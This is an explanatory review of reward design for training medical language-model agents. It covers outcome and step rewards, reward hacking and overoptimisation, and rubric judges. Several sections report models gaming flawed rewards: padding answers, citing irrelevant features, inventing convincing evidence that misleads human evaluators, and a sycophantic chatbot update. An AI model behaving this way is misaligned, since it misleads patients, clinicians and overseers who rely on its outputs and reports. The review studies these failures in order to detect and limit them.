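Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee a good consultation either. Qwen3-4B, trained with SFT and GRPO, passed a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, even though parts of its conversation were garbled. It ran out of steps and then recorded a broad diagnosis with high confidence. None of the four components measures whether the patient could have understood the model.

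### Fewer questions after outcome-only training

Murphy and Saenz could measure the effect of a reward more exactly because they had set all the probabilities in their simulator. They could therefore calculate the best sequence of questions for every case and compare the trained model with it. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on three tasks: assessing chest or abdominal pain, reviewing a request to renew a prescription, and choosing the intensity of blood-thinning treatment.

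On the pain task, they compared the outcome reward above with two alternatives. One adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty. The other trains questioning and deciding separately, so the model gets no benefit from rushing to a decision while still gathering information. They evaluated every version with the original outcome reward.

| Training on the pain task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases matched | Questions per case |
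|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate questioning and deciding | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

A case counts as "matched" if at least one of 12 attempts earned a reward within 0.03 of the best policy's. This shows what a model can do occasionally, which is much easier than doing it reliably.

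Training on the outcome alone raised the model's average reward but cut its questions to less than half the best policy's average of 3.9. In one abdominal emergency, the best policy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. Choosing an intermediate option such as admission can raise the average reward because emergencies are rare and the option works tolerably well for other patients.

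#### Paying for information

The information credit uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Writing H_t for the entropy after question t, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \left(H_{t-1} - H_t\right)$$

where λ sets how much a given reduction in uncertainty is worth. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the woman is having a heart attack, and a normal second troponin test lowers it to 1%. Entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.056. With λ = 0.2 the test earns a credit of 0.054, which more than pays for its cost of 0.03. With λ = 0.1 it earns 0.027, slightly less than the cost.

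If the second test is abnormal and raises the probability to 40%, entropy rises to 0.673. The agent then loses 0.07 under this formula, even though the test has uncovered a possible heart attack. The credit can't be negative on average over all possible answers, but in a single consultation it can penalize a question that a doctor would be glad to have asked. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that reducing uncertainty isn't the same as improving the decision. They suggest that a later reward could depend on how likely an answer is to change the best action.

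The credit is also added to the score for the whole consultation, which GRPO then applies to all of the model's turns. A pointless question therefore gets credit for a useful one in the same consultation.

Even so, the information credit helped on the pain task, most clearly among the 35 moderate-risk test cases, where the share matched rose from 38% with the outcome reward to 67%. The gain in average reward was smaller, and the ranges across the three training runs overlapped. The model still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy.

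The evidence on emergencies is very limited because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The untrained model matched one of them. All three runs with information credit still did, but one of the three outcome-only runs no longer did. Training questioning and deciding separately produced a checkpoint that matched both, but the researchers chose it by looking at the test results, and by the end of training the model matched only one again. The model was also bad at stopping at the right time. At the checkpoint that matched both high-risk cases, the share of low-risk cases it matched had fallen from 48% to 4%.

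#### Where the credit did not help

The right amount of credit depends on the task. For blood-thinning treatment, the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.4 after outcome-only training, 2.7 with λ = 0.1 and 4.1 with λ = 0.2, the value used for the pain task. Although λ = 0.1 brought the model close to the right number of questions, it didn't lead to better decisions. The average reward was −0.036, compared with −0.012 with no credit. Asking questions could add little on this task, since even the best policy gets only 0.075 more reward than giving every patient the same treatment without asking anything.

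In the prescription task, the model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on consultations that demonstrated careful questioning. Reinforcement learning then undid part of what the model had learned.

| Training on the prescription task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
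| SFT, then outcome reward plus information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Someone who looked only at the average would choose the version that does worst on the riskiest patients. The information credit barely changed this, although early in training it kept the high-risk reward near its level after SFT.

Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning can restore a step that the SFT examples lack. When they removed all high-risk cases from the SFT data for the pain task, the model never chose emergency treatment, so there was nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those cases, the model chose it in 21% of sampled consultations. Training with information credit then reduced disastrous decisions and raised the average reward on high-risk cases from −0.285 to 0.092. But the share of these cases in which the model made the best decision at least once in 12 attempts fell from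 100% to 14%.

These results all come from one four-billion-parameter model and simulated patients whose findings are either present or absent. Apart from the main comparison on the pain task, each result is from a single training run. The researchers set the action values by hand, and clinical experts haven't validated them. The results are good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a model to end its questioning too soon, but they can't show how often this would happen in a clinic.

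### Choosing which steps earn credit

Murphy and Saenz can calculate how informative a question is because they built the simulator. Nobody knows the probabilities for a realistic patient, so other researchers have used substitutes.

One approach is to have a judge score every turn of the conversation, as Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *DOCTOR-R1*. The judge is a language model that rates each turn on eight qualities, including safety, empathy and how well the model gathers information. The reward for a turn is normally a weighted sum of these ratings, but an unsafe turn gets −1 regardless of its other ratings, and a turn with unsound reasoning or false medical information gets −0.75. These fixed penalties avoid a problem with the rubric for the chest-pain letter, where useful follow-up advice partly made up for an invented X-ray. The final diagnosis earns a separate reward of 1, 0.5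 or 0.

Removing the turn-level scores lowered the model's diagnostic accuracy on MAQuE, a test of medical questioning, from 60% to 52%. Its empathy score fell from 93.8 to 63.2, but its coverage of relevant information fell only from 38.5 to 36.1. So the turn-level scores seem to have changed the model's manner more than the information it gathered. On HealthBench, the model scored 36.3 with both rewards, 32.6 without the turn-level scores and 29.5 after SFT alone. Lai and colleagues note that a language model's scores are only proxies for expert judgement, although two physicians reviewed some of the resulting conversations.

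Published case reports are another source of steps, since they list the tests that doctors actually ordered. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructed these sequences of tests and trained a model to reproduce them. This imitation didn't improve diagnosis compared with simply prompting the model to work in a structured way. Case reports leave out much of what doctors did when something failed. In a written-up case every test is available and every result is useful, and the model got stuck when a consultation didn't go that way. Training worked better when it also included consultations in which larger models had to cope with missing and inconclusive results.

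In a later version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, in a section that has not been peer reviewed. They reward the model for a correct diagnosis and for ordering documented tests. A test earns credit only if the model's next leading diagnosis is at least as close to the true diagnosis as its previous one. They measure the distance by counting links in a *knowledge graph*, a network of diseases and other medical concepts. If the previous leading diagnosis was three links from the true one, the test earns credit if the next is two or three links away, but not four.

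Under this condition, 4.6% of tests were followed by a move away from the truth, compared with 15.2% under a reward for overlap with the documented list of tests. The reward directly controls this share, so the fall is weaker evidence of better diagnosis. A sensible doctor may also move away from the truth for a while, because an ambiguous result can mean that a more dangerous disease should be ruled out first.

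#### Less credit for a diagnosis without evidence

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, give no separate reward for tests. They reduce the reward for a correct diagnosis if the agent hasn't obtained the specialists' reports on the patient's images. If d is the credit for the diagnosis and c is the fraction of available reports that the agent obtained, the reward is

$$R = d\left(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c}\right)$$

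Suppose a case has four reports. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 if the agent has read none of them, 0.55 if it has read one, and 1 if it has read all four. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the agent has read. Because of the square root, the first report adds 0.45 and the last only 0.12, so an agent that would otherwise guess has a strong incentive to read one report but a much weaker one to read them all. In cases without images, the reward depends only on the diagnosis.

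They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. Their version compares whole consultations, and it also compares decisions made at a similar stage in different consultations on the same case, so a good decision can get more credit than the others around it.

On 2,500 test cases, mostly built around rare diseases, this training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24.7% after SFT to 37.1%. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward reached 34.5%. Zhan and colleagues also counted only the correct diagnoses for which the agent had obtained at least half of the available test findings. By that measure, the model improved from 18.8% to 32.5%, while GPT-4o scored 25.7% despite its slightly higher plain accuracy of 37.9%. The improvement over SFT is large, but it comes from the whole training method, and the main ablations do not isolate the effect of the evidence term.

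The agent read more evidence after reinforcement learning, but it got worse at another expert habit, checking that the images came from the examination it had requested. The researchers sometimes gave it an image of the wrong part of the body to see whether it would notice. It caught 73.3% of these errors after SFT and 52.6% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the training signal for spotting faulty images was too coarse, since it didn't distinguish a wrong body part from a wrong type of scan.

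### The risk of freezing custom and rewarding needless tests

Clinicians have good reason to worry that rewarding steps will teach a model to treat habits as requirements. A list of required steps reflects the practice of the people who wrote it, and the model will keep following it after the guideline changes. A list based on old hospital notes might include the ear, nose and throat examination, which was often padding.

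A list can also penalise equally good work. Hsu and colleagues point out that two clinicians with the same laboratory results may reasonably order different tests. A case report documents only some of the reasonable choices. In KlinikeBench, a topic counts as covered only if the model asks about it, so if the patient has already mentioned her family history, the model loses credit unless it asks her again. The check on tools covers only whether the required names appear in the record, not whether the results were useful.

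Another risk is that the model orders needless tests. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the average number of turns spent on examinations, tests and other investigations rose from 10.2 after SFT to 17.8 after reinforcement learning, but the number of actions that revealed anything new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Their reward doesn't penalize extra tests, so a model loses nothing by ordering one more. For a real patient, each extra test can mean delay, cost, discomfort or a false alarm that leads to more tests.

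Rewarding only the outcome can also teach bad habits. In the pain task, it taught the model to ask one question and choose a middling option. Nobody wrote that habit down, so it would be harder to notice and correct than a bad item on a list.

Many defects of a fixed list are also avoidable. A requirement can have conditions, as NICE's request for a detailed history does. A topic can count as covered when the patient brings it up without being asked. A penalty for each test discourages ordering everything, provided that the benefit of a useful test outweighs the penalty. The compulsory steps can be limited to the few whose omission almost any clinician would call a mistake. Physicians agree fairly well about mistakes, so a short list of unacceptable omissions has firmer support than a complete script for the consultation.

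These remedies don't settle how many questions the model should ask. In the blood-thinning experiment, doubling λ was enough to take the model from about the right number to nearly 50% more than the best policy asks. With real patients there is no best policy to compare with, so clinicians would have to read the consultations to judge whether the model asked too many questions or too few.

Hsu and colleagues had a clinician review 300 consultations without knowing which model was which. The clinician judged 18.4% of the SFT model's tests redundant, compared with 49.1% for the model before training. The share of appropriate tests rose from 39.9% to 66.5%. So training on the steps of an investigation can reduce needless testing, at least when the model imitates carefully selected consultations. Physicians reviewed 200 of the consultations from Zhan and colleagues and rated how well the evidence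 supported each diagnosis, giving 83% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. They saw only consultations that an automatic check had already marked as correct, and they did not rate whether the extra tests were necessary.

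## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised

A *proxy reward* is a number that training raises in place of the quality developers want, which is harder to measure. Reward model scores, rubric totals, similarity scores and counts of completed steps are all proxies for qualities such as whether a letter serves the patient and her family doctor. Every proxy scores some outputs wrongly, and training makes this worse when it steers the model towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly.

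### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality, as when the radiology model halved its reports to raise a single metric. *Overoptimisation* means training past the point where further gains in the proxy lower true quality. A model can hack its reward while improving overall. For example, its letters might become both more accurate and more padded, with the judge rewarding both changes. Overoptimisation starts when the added padding harms the letters more than the added accuracy improves them.

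Both differ from ordinary error. If a model misreads a troponin result, more training should make the mistake rarer when the judge marks the letter down for it, but makes it more common when the judge gives extra credit for it.

An overfitted model does well on its training prompts and worse on new ones, so a developer can detect overfitting by using the same judge on prompts held out of training. This test doesn't detect reward hacking, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the new prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of optimising an imperfect proxy, in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of examples. The remedies differ, though, because adding training prompts reduces overfitting but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

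Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Changing from π to π′ would then raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If only the attic earns a reward, the proxy is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If the attic and the bedroom both earn a reward, no choice of rooms earns more than another that includes more rooms.

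The definition is very strict for a model that writes different letters with different probabilities. Suppose three letters have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the letters correctly but is still hackable. A model that writes the best and worst letters half the time each averages 1.5 on both measures. If it switches to always writing the middle letter, its proxy score rises to 2 while its true quality falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix its behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative.

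*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive and argues for a threshold on true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition: a proxy that correlates with true reward under the reference policy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy had. The proxy for the three letters is not hackable by this definition, because fully optimising it produces the best letter. This definition is closer to what a hospital would want to know, which is whether it would have been better off not optimising the model. It is also lenient, because a model that improved a great deal and then lost half the improvement has been overoptimised but doesn't count as hacked.

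### The argument that a good proxy can fail

Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As an argument about training, the law depends on several premises, each open to question.

Outside mathematics and programming, the proxy and true quality nearly always disagree about some outputs, but some disagreements are harmless. For example, a judge that takes a tenth off every letter's score leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

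The argument also assumes that the disagreements are worse among outputs unlike those on which the developers checked the proxy. In the usual example, longer letters in the training data tend to be more complete, so a reward model may learn that longer is better. This works well enough for letters of one or two pages, but the data contain no ten-page letters to show where it fails. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. However, proxies get worse on unfamiliar outputs at different rates, and some are already poor on familiar ones. Word overlap, for example, can favour a report with the opposite finding.

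A flaw in the reward also does harm only if the model samples letters that the reward overrates, because on-policy training reinforces only what the model samples. This protection weakens as training goes on, because each small step towards a flaw makes the next one more likely. It also weakens as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward actively, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

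The last premise is that choosing outputs for their high proxy scores also selects errors in their favour. This is the safest premise, but by itself it doesn't make quality fall. Suppose the proxy is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the share of any gain in the proxy that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

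If the noise in the proxy has a third of the variance of true quality, three-quarters of every gain in the proxy score is real. Quality rises by less than the score, but it keeps rising. It falls only if there is a further problem, such as the proxy's errors growing as the outputs become more unusual, or attempts to gain undeserved credit using up something valuable, like the reader's attention. Gao and colleagues think errors on unfamiliar outputs caused most of the falls they saw.

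The argument therefore shows that quality can fall under optimisation, but not how soon, which depends on the proxy and the training method.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans, and they defined its "gold" scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

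They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, but the picked responses come from a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the gold score starting at 0, the curves that fitted best were

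$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast true quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation lowers it. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n sampling is d − 0.25d². It peaks at d = 2, where the slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero.

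| Distance d | KL divergence | Responses to choose from, n | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Picking from 22,000 letters is no better than picking from six, and at d = 4 the improvement disappears entirely. Few developers would sample that many letters for one prompt. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and its prediction held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

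For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero when d ≈ 7.4. Whatever the constants, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so its slower fall doesn't mean it is safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

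Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A few hundred choices by specialists may therefore be too few to train a reward model, although the 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3 models and may be lower for modern ones. A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

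The formula also suggests why fresh labels help. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal rounds, and before each round they collect new comparisons on the model's current outputs and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, final true quality is βd log k higher than with a single round, a result Gao and colleagues derived but did not test. In the reinforcement-learning example, dividing the distance of 7.4 into two rounds would leave true quality at about 2.6 instead of 0.

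The experiment leaves out the effect of mistaken labels, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. A person can choose a response that only appears to be what she wants.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then used GPT-4 to estimate how often the summaries beat human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement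 learning fitted the results well, though a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest IPO model showed little or none.

This happens because the loss does not determine how likely the model is to write anything outside the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible responses, the letters A, B and C. Suppose one expert prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no expert has seen C. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model also writes them equally often. The loss is the same whether A and B get 50% each or 0.5% each, with the remaining 99% on C.

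A developer can't detect the decline from the training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses had little or no correlation with the quality of what it wrote. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models must have been exploiting features other than length.

The same thing happens with rubric rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to the hardest HealthBench conversations. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger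 judge can also be wrong, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with a weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, removed the doubt about the stronger judge by choosing a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the request that mattered. One of the imperfect judges checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to add them. In one example from late in training, it cited eight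 features when only three mattered. The judge's score reached 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs that trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

Among the other defects, random mistakes in the judge weakened the learning signal, while errors that preserved the ranking of answers did no harm. The model exploited only the over-generous judges. The judge that ignored irrelevant features reduced true quality in all ten repetitions, but the amount varied too much to predict. The models were small and the task was narrow, so the numbers won't transfer to medicine. The pattern is still informative because many clinical criteria reward a letter for mentioning something and deduct nothing for including unnecessary material.

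### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the proxy was reasonably accurate, but it doesn't correct the proxy's errors. Suppose the reference model writes a padded letter and an accurate one equally often, and the proxy wrongly scores the padded letter 1 point higher. The policy that maximises the objective writes the padded letter 73% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and 52% of the time with a weight of 10. A stronger penalty brings the share closer to 50%, but no penalty makes the accurate letter more common than it was under the reference model.

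When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, a developer who can occasionally measure true quality could do as well without the penalty by stopping training when quality peaks.

There is also a case in which the penalty may not even limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the error is enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

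$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose a few unusual letters get huge scores by mistake. A model can raise its average score by 10 points by writing a letter that scores 1,000 once in every hundred letters, or one that scores a million once in every hundred thousand. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rarely the reference model writes such letters. The table compares a heavy-tailed score distribution, where the probability of a score above x is 1/x², with a light-tailed one, where it is e⁻ˣ.

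| Score of the freak letter | How often the trained model writes one | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty for the extra 10 points is close to zero, and it shrinks as the extreme scores get larger. The other 99,999 letters are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

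Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores, but found none worth exploiting. If a model wrote the best of them 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about sudden, extreme failures in those reward models, but less so about gradual ones, because the favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to be violated in practice. For instance, a response's length can affect both its quality and the error in its score.

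A bounded reward, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, can't have a heavy tail, so using one rules out the catastrophic case. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen, including with the bounded rubric scores that Yang and colleagues used.

### Human approval as a proxy

A person's approval is also only a proxy for quality. A rater who lacks the time or knowledge to check an answer has to judge it by signs of quality, such as confidence, detail and consistency. Training on those ratings then rewards answers that show these signs, whether or not they are right.

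Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained seven-billion-parameter models first by imitation and then with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of this task and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

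They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who knew the programming language. The evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
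| Questions, evaluations of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as long on the second model's answers and wrote slightly more tests for its programs, so they were not simply being careless with it. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

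RLHF had made errors harder to catch with the checks the evaluators used. Before RLHF, wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, their arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing, and in one case it included made-up statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs passed even though they failed the full set.

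The time limits made the evaluators' work hard, because a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes much longer than three minutes to read and they could only spot-check it. The models were also small by current standards, and the tasks had one right answer. But many professionals would rate a model's output in much the same way, checking a long document hurriedly between appointments.

A few months later, the same kind of problem appeared in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down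 ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good, and users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. Testing with users could not expose the fault, because it measured the same approval that training had rewarded.

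### Do expert raters escape the problem?

Expertise should help with mistakes that are visible in the text. If a letter confidently says that a normal ECG rules out a heart attack, a cardiologist will notice the mistake, while a layperson may not. OpenAI's testers also noticed something that the users' ratings hadn't shown.

But expertise can't supply missing facts, such as whether the patient ever had the chest X-ray that a letter mentions. Specialists can also accept machine-written text too readily, as eye surgeons sometimes did when correcting a model's drafts.

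Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their study can't show how much expertise would have reduced the errors. The people judging the programs were experienced programmers, which suggests that familiarity with the work isn't enough to prevent errors. Giving more time to the raters who supply the training labels may not be enough either. The reward model for the question task was trained on evaluations made without a time limit, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose by 24 percentage points.

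Experts with enough time and the full patient record would probably do much better, but they are the most expensive raters to hire, and training needs far more ratings than they could give. They could instead check a small sample of the highest-scoring outputs at intervals during training, using the full record. If the model has learned to produce outputs that score higher than they deserve, they are most likely to be among those with the highest scores.

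## How models exploit rubrics and automated judges, and what limits it

A poor letter can get a high rubric score for two reasons. The judge may credit it with something it doesn't do, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Using a more accurate judge fixes only the first problem.

### A judge's error and a missing criterion

Of the two letters about the woman with chest pain, letter A scored 0.86 and letter B scored 0.71. Letter B lost 4 points for reporting a chest X-ray that she never had. If the judge doesn't notice the error, letter B keeps all 10 of its points and its score rises to 1.00, above letter A's.

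The error also changes what GRPO reinforces. In the earlier group of four letters, letter D also invents the X-ray, so the same judge would not penalise it either. Letter B's advantage rises from +0.39 to +1.41, and letter A's falls from +1.18 to +0.47. The update now favours letter B most strongly, despite its invented finding.

Now suppose the judge makes no mistakes, but the rubric has no criterion about invented findings. Letter A earns 8 of the 10 available points and letter B earns all 10, so letter B wins again. A better judge would give the same result.

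The reward looks the same whether the judge makes an error or the rubric is missing a criterion. A developer can find judge errors by having a better judge mark the same letters against the same rubric. To find missing criteria, someone has to assess the letters without the rubric.

### How much undeserved credit the judges gave

Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the responses against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

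Their main measure is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. They calculated it every 25 training steps, counting a criterion as newly credited if the training judge credited it now but had not at the previous check. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject 8 points' worth, the share is 40%.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
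|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. Larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem: the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

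With the strong judge, the share of credits that were undeserved held steady at 15–21%. Roughly one credit in six was already undeserved before training, when this judge wrongly credited 4.8% of all medical criteria and the model met only about 29% of the rubric. The steady share suggests that the model did not learn to exploit the strong judge's mistakes in particular, while the rise with the weak judge suggests that it did learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

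The panel also consists of models, so it may share errors with the judges it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong training judge and 76.3 for the weak one. So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, there is little reason to think the panel is closer to the experts. The experts marked responses from older GPT-4 models, so nobody has checked the panel on the responses that training produced.

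HealthBench gives some independent support because physicians wrote its criteria, although GPT-4.1 graded the responses. On HealthBench, the run with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain, while the run with the strong judge rose from 0.214 to 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the judge's error behind each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

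| Error | Share | How it might affect the chest-pain letter |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a second troponin test and a time for it. The letter gives no time. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that a normal ECG does not rule out a heart attack. The letter only says that tests will continue. |
| Accepting something related | 29.4% | The criterion asks what the family doctor should follow up. The letter says that follow-up is important. |

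The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types of error made up nearly the same share of each judge's total. Developers could make errors in the first row less likely by splitting compound criteria, as PRBench did by requiring each criterion to test only one thing. The other two types would remain, because they depend on how literally the judge reads the text.

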